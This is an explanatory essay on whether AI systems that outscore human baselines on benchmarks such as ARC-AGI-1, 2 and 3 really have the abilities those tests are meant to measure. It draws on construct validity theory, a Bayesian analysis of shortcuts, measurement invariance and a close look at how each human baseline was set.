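# Do AI benchmark scores above human baselines show the ability the test was meant to measure?

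## What it means to say that an AI beats humans on a test

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One popular benchmark, MMLU, has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions, or items, on 57 topics from anatomy to law, according to the journalist Ananya in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (2024). Benchmark builders often give the items to a group of people too and use the result, such as the group's median score, as the human baseline. When a system scores above that baseline, its developers or the press commonly report that AI beats humans at reading, common sense or reasoning, depending on the benchmark's name. Such reports conflate a claim about a score, which others can check by repeating the test, with a claim about an ability, which has to be inferred from the score.

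In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that had just been tested on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games without instructions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that builds the test, the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Six months earlier, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had reported that the best AI systems scored 0.26%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that almost no room for improvement remains. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the company had declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone, but repeated its position that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It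 pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

Both sides accepted the numbers but disagreed about how much they show about the intended ability, which is the ability a benchmark's authors say it measures. For ARC-AGI-3, that is the ability to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) use terms from cognitive science to distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on the test, such as its score, from competence, which is the underlying general ability the test is meant to evaluate.

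Performance can exceed competence even within a single game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions with the mistaken theory that clicking teleported the character. That level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the second required the real mechanic, which involved pushing things and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. Competence can also exceed performance. Beger and colleagues found that when models received puzzles as images, they often described the right rule but failed to produce the right answer.

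### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC tests go back to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns a new skill from little experience, and created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to try to measure this.

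Each item is a puzzle made of coloured grids, from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver sees a few demonstrations, about three on average, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must then infer the rule and build the output grid for a new test input, including working out the grid's height and width. Chollet kept language and factual knowledge out of the puzzles. The only prior knowledge they require is what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, how to count small quantities, and elementary geometry such as symmetry and inside versus outside.

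ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a puzzle small enough to describe in words. Every grid is two cells by two, and each input has one coloured cell, with colours identified by number. The three demonstration inputs have colour 1 in the top-left cell, colour 4 in the bottom-left and colour 6 in the bottom-left. In each output, all four cells have the input's colour. The test input has colour 8 in the bottom-right cell. The demonstrations never used colour 8, so copying an earlier output would give the wrong answer, and none of their inputs had a coloured cell in that corner. A person would probably say that the coloured cell fills the grid, and answer with four cells of colour 8, which is correct.

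A grader, which may be an answer key, a program or a judge, decides whether an answer earns credit. For ARC puzzles, a program compares the submitted grid with the stored solution, and a grid with even one wrong cell earns nothing. The program does not check what rule was used to produce the grid. Chollet originally allowed three tries per test input, but ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)* now sets the limit at two for both people and machines.

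This matters because more than one rule can fit the demonstrations. Models usually receive the grids as numbers. In the puzzle above, the rule "find the largest number and write it in every cell" matches all three demonstrations and gives the right answer to the test. So does "add up the four numbers and write the total in every cell". Neither rule involves a coloured cell spreading through a grid, and both depend on arbitrary number codes. If the puzzle's author had coded empty cells as 9, the largest-number rule would have produced a blank grid. A shortcut is a way of reaching credited answers without using the intended ability.

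Beger and colleagues found a real example in ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC. The intended rule of one puzzle was to output the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead gave a rule that amounted to listing the least frequent colour codes, sorting them by number and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations, and the model's output was correct. Beger and colleagues describe such a rule as different from the abstraction the puzzle was meant to elicit, not as wrong.

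ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format as the original but harder puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that people could solve many of the original puzzles almost at a glance, while the new ones took their participants 2.7 minutes on average. Most of the added difficulty comes from combining rules. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the input to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that has its shape. In another, a contextual cue determines which side of the grid the shapes stack up on. Some puzzles define their own symbols. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

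At first, AI scores were much lower on the new items. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. That gap has since closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in this year's competition scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with a top score of 91.25%. People in ARC Prize's sample averaged 66% on the public set, which the foundation calibrated to be as difficult as the private one.

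### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to gather evidence by acting, whereas in the grid puzzles all the evidence is visible at once. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, chooses undo, or clicks on a cell, though most games offer only some of these actions. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

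Players of ARC-AGI-3 do not learn the rules or the goal in advance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation gave people and models the same short prompt and list of available actions. The version for models tells them that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

*ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) describes one of the preview games, ls20, in which the player must match the colour, shape and rotation of a target square, then reach the square before running out of energy. The task is easy to describe, but a new player first has to discover which object the keys move, that a row of small purple dots is an energy supply, and that there is a target at all. Sawtell-Rickson tried to write programs for two of the games by hand, and about 80% of the code was for interpreting the picture.

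ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on action efficiency, meaning how few actions a system needs to finish a level compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more than early ones. A total of 60% therefore does not mean that a system finished 60% of the levels. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length or use tools between moves without affecting its count.

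A long game also requires software to pass the screen to the model, return its moves and keep a record of earlier turns. The software around a model during a test is called the harness, and it determines the model's tools, memory and input format. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from turn to turn.

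### Earlier claims that machines had passed people

AI systems were reported to beat humans on tests even when they were far weaker than today's. In January 2018, programs from Alibaba and Microsoft scored slightly higher than humans on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), and news outlets announced that computers could now read better than people. Each SQuAD item consisted of a question and a Wikipedia passage, and the answer was always a run of words in the passage. Finding those words takes some reading, but not the ability to follow a book-length argument or to notice that a passage doesn't answer the question.

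GLUE, a set of nine language tasks released in 2018, was meant to test "general language understanding". Systems passed its human baseline about a year later. Researchers replaced it in 2019 with a harder set, SuperGLUE, and by January 2021 systems from Microsoft and Google had passed its human baseline too.

In 2024 a *Nature* headline began "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The article reported on Stanford University's annual AI Index, which compared AI and human scores on benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension" and "visual commonsense reasoning". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) replied in a newsletter post, *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* She did not dispute the scores, but argued that beating humans on a particular benchmark named after a general ability "is not the same as AI surpassing humans on ...".

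Mitchell gave four reasons for the gap. The training data might include the test questions. It might also include questions similar enough that a system could answer by following familiar patterns. A system might exploit accidental clues, as one skin-cancer classifier did when it relied on the rulers that appeared more often in photographs of malignant growths. And a high score might not correlate with real-world ability in a machine the way it does in a person. Yanai Elazar, a language-model researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar point to Ananya about two tests of common sense. In these tests, the test-taker must work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a tree has crashed through the roof and the owner must get "it" repaired, "it" could be the tree or the roof. Answering may well take common sense, but the items measure only whether the test-taker interprets the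 pronoun correctly.

None of this proves that the systems of 2024 lacked these abilities. Mitchell objects to inferring an ability directly from a benchmark's name, and that objection applies equally to stronger systems, which may well have the ability.

Chollet had designed ARC with some of these problems in mind, and it remained difficult for AI systems for five years. Then, in late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with far more computation, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first time a system surpassed the test's nominal human baseline. The question Mitchell had raised about language tests now applied to ARC as well. Beger and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a high score on ARC-AGI-1 reflects the robust competence that the puzzles were meant to measure, and *PotARCin* (2026) returned to the question once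 scores were close to the maximum.

### From a score to an ability

Someone might infer from "GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels" that "GPT-6 Astra finds its way around unfamiliar situations better than most people do". Before looking at any particular test, it would help to know what sort of evidence can support such an inference. The comparison also depends on who the people were, how hard they tried, and whether the median covers everyone who started or only those who finished.

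The AI may be able to use a shortcut to answer the items, or it may have trained on the same items or thousands like them. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the grader may accept answers that a system can produce with little effort. Test designers try to prevent these problems, with varying success. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, so someone also has to decide which one to attribute to the model.

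A score that passes all these checks is still a score on puzzles or games, and an employer or a regulator will want to know whether it predicts performance on other work. More testing may not settle whether a system that finishes every level by a route no person would take has the ability the designers set out to measure, or a different one that earns the same score.

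## How a score becomes evidence of an ability

Psychologists were inferring abilities from scores long before anyone tested AI systems. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what evidence should support a test before publication. Existing standards didn't suit tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), by two members of the committee, explained the new standard for such tests. It defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. For a benchmark, the construct is the ability it is meant to measure.

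Some tests need no construct. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks may only want to predict who will work fast in the factory, and can compare the scores with later output. A spelling teacher can draw words at random from the list that pupils had to learn. A test of anxiety does need a construct, because no single outcome or agreed list of tasks settles who is prone to anxiety. The tester has to work out what else should be true if the score reflects anxiety, and then check whether it is.

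Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no match.) X might measure anxiety, but it might also measure ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too. X also correlates at 0.68 with another anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with students' career aims. A test of ambition should correlate with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

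They called this web of expected relations a nomological network. Without one, a claim about a construct can't be tested. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory of the construct or the experiment. They also warned against asking whether a test is valid as such: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 could be good evidence that the model can finish similar games but poor evidence of artificial general intelligence.

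Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) described two ways in which a score can misrepresent a construct. A test may be too narrow, as SQuAD was for reading in general. Or something other than the construct may make the test harder or easier for some people. Long, difficult sentences in a science exam lower the scores of poor readers who know the science. Stray clues in the format raise scores, and so does familiar material, such as a piece that a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows. Shortcuts and contamination can also raise the scores of AI systems. Messick thought that every test has both problems to some degree, so a tester has to find out how large they are.

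### Four steps from answers to an ability

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing down each claim involved in interpreting a score, then evaluating the claims one by one. Kane distinguishes the steps of scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The claim that AI beats people at reasoning is a conclusion about an ability rather than a decision, but it still relies on the first three steps.

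Scoring turns a system's answers into a number. It requires a correct answer key, a grader that gives credit only to answers that deserve it, and a record of the harness, which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score. The formula for the total also matters. Messick discusses Kane's example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. A simple total lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, even if a calculus student needs them all.

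Generalisation is the step from the items on the test to all items of that kind, and the evidence for it comes from sampling. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 items right. If the items are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the system's success rate over all such items is probably between 72% and 88%. A human baseline of 75% falls inside that range. The real uncertainty may be larger, because benchmark authors rarely draw items at random and items often resemble one another. For example, a hundred levels from ten games provide less information than a hundred unrelated puzzles.

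Extrapolation means inferring performance in other settings from performance on the test, such as from ARC puzzles to office work, and the tester needs results from those settings to support it. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a check from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen for tests that pupils have been coached to take. The test can still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both their scores and their schoolwork, but it is a poor one if only their scores improve. AI developers can apply the same check after training a model on thousands of puzzles in a benchmark's style.

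The last step is to infer, from the score, the ability that supposedly explains it. Besides correlations like those for test X, testers can study how people reach their answers. Cronbach and Meehl cite a US Navy aptitude test on relative movement, which turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Messick suggests asking test-takers to think aloud, or recording their eye movements and response times. He considers such studies possibly the most illuminating evidence. Beger and colleagues gathered similar evidence by asking models to state the rule behind each of their answers to ARC-style puzzles, although a model's stated rule may differ from the process that produced its answer.

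### How much evidence a claim needs

Not every claim depends on all of these steps. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the evidence according to the claim. Suppose a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. Someone might conclude that it can also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Anyone can check the first claim by giving the system those questions. The paper calls such a directly measurable target a criterion. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, which can't be measured directly, so the Olympiad score needs much more support before it can count as a measure of it.

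They sort the evidence as follows:

| What the claim is about | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The same thing the test measures | The items cover the whole subject, and the result holds in other conditions |
| Another measurable result | In addition, test scores predict that result |
| A construct | In addition, scores on the parts of the test relate to one another as theory predicts, agree with other measures of the construct, and differ from measures of other things |

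They also want testers to consider the consequences of using a test. For instance, a focus on Olympiad problems might draw researchers away from other forms of reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim is that a system can answer such questions accurately. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions test specialised knowledge. But the selection may leave out some topics, and the GPQA paper does not compare GPQA results with results on other multiple-choice science tests. A broader claim is that the system can answer specialised scientific questions in general, including ones without answer options. The broadest is that it has general reasoning abilities that carry over beyond human specialisms.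 To support that claim, researchers would need a nomological network for AI reasoning, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that nobody has built one.

Unlike Messick, who treated all evidence about a test as evidence of construct validity, Salaudeen and colleagues think a test can be useful even when researchers disagree about what it measures. If Olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, a teacher who cares only about the textbook can use Olympiad scores without a theory of mathematical reasoning. That seems right when the use is fixed. But Cronbach and Meehl had pointed out that a counsellor often has to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has collected any correlations. A company that plans to give an AI system a new kind of job has the same problem. It has to rely on some general idea of what the system can do, so it matters whether the test measured that ability.

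### Weighing a score against other explanations

Probability theory gives a compact way to express how much a score should change someone's mind. Let "score" mean that a system scored above the human baseline. Then

P(ability given score) / P(no ability given score) = [P(ability) / P(no ability)] × [P(score given ability) / P(score given no ability)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the system has the ability given its score. The first bracket is the prior odds, the same odds before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often systems with the ability would get such a score divided by how often systems without it would.

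A hypothetical benchmark consists of small grid puzzles. As in the two-by-two example above, writing the largest number in every cell usually earns credit. A second version recodes the colours so that this shortcut fails. Before a new system is tested, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it can infer the intended rules, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails |
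|---|---:|---:|
| P(score given ability) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(score given no ability) | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.33 | 20 |
| Prior odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Posterior odds | 1 to 3 | 5 to 1 |
| Probability of the ability after the score | 25% | 83% |

The same score raises the probability that the system has the ability from 20% to 25% on one version and to 83% on the other. A system with the ability does equally well on both, so the difference comes entirely from how well a system without it can do. Someone who starts at 50% would end at 57% or 95%. People with different priors can still agree on how strong the evidence is.

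An observer often doesn't know whether a shortcut exists. If the observer thinks the two versions equally likely, the chance of a high score without the ability is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.32. The likelihood ratio drops to 2.5 and the final probability to 38%. A reasonable suspicion of a shortcut can remove most of a score's value as evidence, even if nobody has found one. Researchers can restore much of that value by looking hard for a shortcut and finding none.

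Further tests help most when they could mislead us for different reasons. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would bring the odds to 100 to 1. But if the same shortcut works on both tests, a system that used it to pass one will probably pass the other, and the second result adds little evidence. Cronbach and Meehl likewise gave more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than to repeated predictions about similar ones.

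This calculation assumes that a system either has an ability or lacks it. Most abilities come in degrees, so a claim about an ability should include a level, such as being better than the median person at inferring rules from three demonstrations.

### Why a test that works for people may not work for machines

People who lack the ability a test measures often have little chance of a high score. Few people can memorise thousands of answers, and someone who does well on a vocabulary test usually does fairly well on arithmetic and general knowledge too. People also have similar bodies and senses, and those who sit the same exam have often had similar schooling. Test makers can assume all this about people, but some of it may not hold for a language model.

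Roschelle, in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, explains that exam makers try out candidate questions on a sample of students, keep those that separate stronger students from weaker ones, and throw out the rest. This procedure shows that the questions work for people like those in the sample, but not whether they separate better AI models from worse ones. Roschelle also argues that language models lack the organised knowledge of an expert, but the point about exam questions would apply even to a model that had it.

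The missing property is called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a 2025 position paper, explains that a test has this property if its items measure the same thing in different groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formal condition as F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*), where *x* is the answers, *w* is the level of the trait, *v* is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. This means that once we know test-takers' level of the trait, also knowing whether they are people or machines should not help us predict their answers.

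A common model for a single item is *x* = *a* + *λw* + *e*, where *x* is the score on the item, *w* is the level of the trait, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on the trait, *a* is a baseline and *e* is noise. Under strong invariance, *a* and *λ* are the same for people and machines. Metric invariance is weaker and requires only *λ* to match, which isn't enough to compare people's average score with a machine's. If *a* is half a point higher for machines, a machine will outscore a person with the same level of the trait by half a point on average.

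Testers can also look for individual items that favour one group. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines differential item functioning as a case where test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. Suppose 70% of people at some level of ability solve a puzzle, but 95% of models at the same level do, because the puzzle has appeared in many online tutorials. Testers could then drop the puzzle. However, this method can miss an advantage that all the items share, because testers usually estimate ability from the other items on the test. If all the items were in the training data, they would all be easier for the models, and the models would appear more able.

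Most direct comparisons of people and language models have used questionnaires rather than tests of reasoning. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points on the scale. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits found in people. Yet a common measure of internal consistency was sometimes acceptable, so a tester who checked only that could have missed the problem.

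*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports similar trouble with 37 models that answered surveys as if they were human respondents. The models gave similar answers to items that people treat as being about different things. On one questionnaire, the usual index of similarity to the human pattern was misleading for 10 of the models, because shuffling the items at random could produce values just as high. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. The scores were moderately stable when the researchers reworded the items and prompts, but they did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes indicated the opposite.

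It isn't clear how far this carries over to reasoning benchmarks, because agreeing with everything won't produce the right answer to a puzzle. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives one way to compare people and models on such items, which is to estimate how difficult each item is for each group and then correlate the two sets of difficulties. In simulations, the correlation fell as more items worked differently in the two groups, even when the groups had similar abilities.

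Some evidence also suggests that test items can work in similar ways for people and models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 language models answered questions about everyday causes and effects. People were right 71% of the time on average. The models tended to struggle with the same categories of question as people did, and small changes in wording often caused errors in both groups. Similar errors make it more plausible that a test measures the same thing in people and models, but they don't show invariance. Two groups can find the same items hard for different reasons, and one group can still have an advantage on all of them.

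### What it means when benchmark scores rise together

AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. A statistical procedure can infer a hidden quantity, called a factor, from such correlations. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in models' scores on ten benchmarks, which range from graduate science questions to coding. Psychologists have taken a similar pattern in people as a sign of general intelligence, but it may not be one in AI models.

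Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the factor mostly reflects model size. Larger models, which have more adjustable parameters, do better on nearly everything. If a model's score on one mathematics benchmark predicts its geography score as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics benchmark, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

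To test this, Kearns collected results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and following objects as they change places. The standard approach is a factor model, *x* = *Lf* + *e*. For each AI model, *x* lists the scores, *f* lists a few hidden abilities, *L* gives how much each task depends on each ability, and *e* is error. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" makes the abilities *f* depend partly on the logarithm of the AI model's number of parameters. Because scores flatten out near chance and near 100%, Kearns also first converts each score *b* to log[(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *b*)], up to a shift and scaling, where *c* is the score from guessing.

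The standard statistical model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. The size of the AI models explained about 47% of the differences between them on this factor. In the structured model, no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some feel for meaning, and keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the "general ability" found in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

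The results only partly support this. Converting the scores without adding model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the conversion seems to have removed the dominant factor. Size clearly matters too, because the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the estimated effect of size from the scores. But size still leaves much of the shared variation unexplained.

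Kearns also checked whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The advantage over the earlier method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The model is a promising start for measuring construct validity, but so far it has been tried on only one multiple-choice benchmark.

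Another reason for caution about all such analyses is that developers choose which models to release and may hold back those that do badly, whereas psychologists try to sample people from a population. A correlation across released models can help predict how the next model will do on a similar benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that the benchmarks measure an ability in the psychologists' sense.

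### What benchmark papers report

Benchmark authors could supply much of the missing evidence themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often they do, using papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced 46,114 papers to 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims.

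About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely accept. About 53% of papers offered evidence of construct validity, though this could be as little as an argument that the tasks were realistic. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real lead from luck.

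Sampling was often weak as well. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and it covers nothing as recent as ARC-AGI-3.

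Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, even though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful that the scores measure logical reasoning. Only 32% of the papers they reviewed included a human baseline, so comparisons with people often have no basis.

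## How human baselines are set, and what exceeding one shows

A benchmark that includes a human baseline usually gives it as a single number. It may be the average score of people recruited online, the score of one gifted volunteer, or the share of items that at least one member of a group could solve. These measures can differ by more than 30 points on the same items, so an AI system can score above one "human level" and below another.

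### ARC-AGI-1: two testers and 946 crowd-workers

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's private evaluation set scored 97% and 98%, and that together they solved every puzzle. These are the highest individual scores quoted for ARC-AGI-1. The two were probably not typical, since the ARC-AGI-2 paper by Chollet and colleagues describes scores above 97% as within reach of people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution.

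*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested a much larger group of 1,729 people, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Of these, 946 got puzzles from the public evaluation set. Each person got five random puzzles, with no time limit per puzzle and up to three tries at each, and learned after every try whether the answer was right. Participants earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described their solution adequately. Those given the evaluation puzzles solved 64.2% of them on average.

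That average depends on the number of tries. People solved 47.8% of the puzzles after one try (pass@1) and 60.2% after two (pass@2). AI systems get two tries at ARC puzzles, so 60.2% is the fairer comparison. However, when ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it listed the human average on ARC-AGI-1 as 64.2%, in a table it described as showing pass@2 scores.

About a quarter of the 946 participants left before finishing their five puzzles. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the average would have been 55.9% if all the missing attempts had failed, and 68.9% if they had all succeeded.

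The average also doesn't show how much people differ. Among participants, 34% solved every puzzle they tried and 17% solved none. If everyone had had the same 64% chance on each random puzzle, about 11% would have solved all five and fewer than 1% would have solved none. People who left after only one or two puzzles account for some of this difference. A system that scores 70% is therefore above the average but below many individuals.

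o3's preview version scored 76% and 88%, above the crowd-workers' average and below the scores of the two testers. The model, the crowd-workers and the testers also worked on different sets of puzzles. o3 was tested on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize withholds from the public but shows to commercial models during testing. The crowd-workers saw the public evaluation set, which Chollet and colleagues say has generally been easier than the private one. The crowd-workers might have done worse on hidden puzzles, so o3's 88% is fairly good evidence that it did better than a typical crowd-worker. It is not evidence that o3 had caught up with people who are good at such puzzles.

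### ARC-AGI-2: what a listed 100% means

ARC Prize's launch table gives the human panel 100% on ARC-AGI-2. This means at least two people solved each puzzle within two tries, out of the nine or ten who usually attempted it. For puzzles with more than one test grid, solving one grid counted as solving the puzzle. No single person earned the 100% score, since each participant attempted about 33 of the 1,848 test grids.

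Such a rule gives a very high figure even when individuals often fail. If ten people each had a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them would solve it 98.9% of the time. The developers also dropped puzzles that fewer than two people had solved, so the figure had to be 100%. The figure does show that members of the public can solve these puzzles, which ARC Prize needed to establish for a test meant to be easy for people. But a single AI system's score is not comparable with it. A comparable AI figure would count every puzzle that at least two out of ten systems could solve.

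Averages for individuals are much lower, and there are several of them:

| Human figure for ARC-AGI-2 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 75% | Attempts at puzzles in the final benchmark, averaged by puzzle |
| 66% | All attempts at test grids in the final benchmark |
| 62% | All attempts in the study, including those at puzzles that the developers later dropped |
| 60% | The panel's average in ARC Prize's launch table |
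| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the semi-private set |

The last row comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Its author read from a chart that an average of 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle, which is 53% of nine participants or 48% of ten. The author suspects that easy training puzzles raise the 75% figure. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the semi-private set, about the same as the average person by this estimate, but the leaderboard showed it 47 points behind humans. The best entry in this year's competition scored 91%, above every average in the table.

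The averages may understate what people can do. The 407 participants worked for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $150 plus $5 per solved puzzle. As the forum post points out, someone who wants to earn the most in a fixed time should skip hard puzzles and look for easy ones. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a hard puzzle after a quick look could count as a failure.

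Some puzzles may also have been too hard or too ambiguous for people to average a high score. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that at least two people in a group of nine will solve it, so some of these puzzles will have met the selection rule. ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer and gives this as a reason for allowing two tries.

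### The people who played ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize ran what it believes is the largest human study for any AI benchmark. Its announcement lists 458 participants, but the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants were members of the public with varied incomes, jobs and education, and they played at a testing centre in San Francisco. Chollet, posting as fchollet on Hacker News, wrote that many of them were unemployed or under-employed. The staff never mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing to participants.

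A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game finished. People played about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the level they were on. They were prompted to stop after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. The analysis leaves out a few participants who rushed through the games with little effort. ARC Prize had earlier collected data from people who played preview games online, but decided not to base scores on it because some of those people might have played anonymously before their first recorded run.

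ARC Prize says that "ARC-AGI-3 is 100% solvable by humans". As with ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two people finished each game, and the developers revised or dropped games that failed this requirement. The rows of the foundation's results table for the 25 public games add up to 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) ended with the player finishing the game. In 15 of the 25 games, most players did not finish. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The developers made the private games, which they use to rank models, harder than the public ones for both people and AI, so the completion rate there may be lower.

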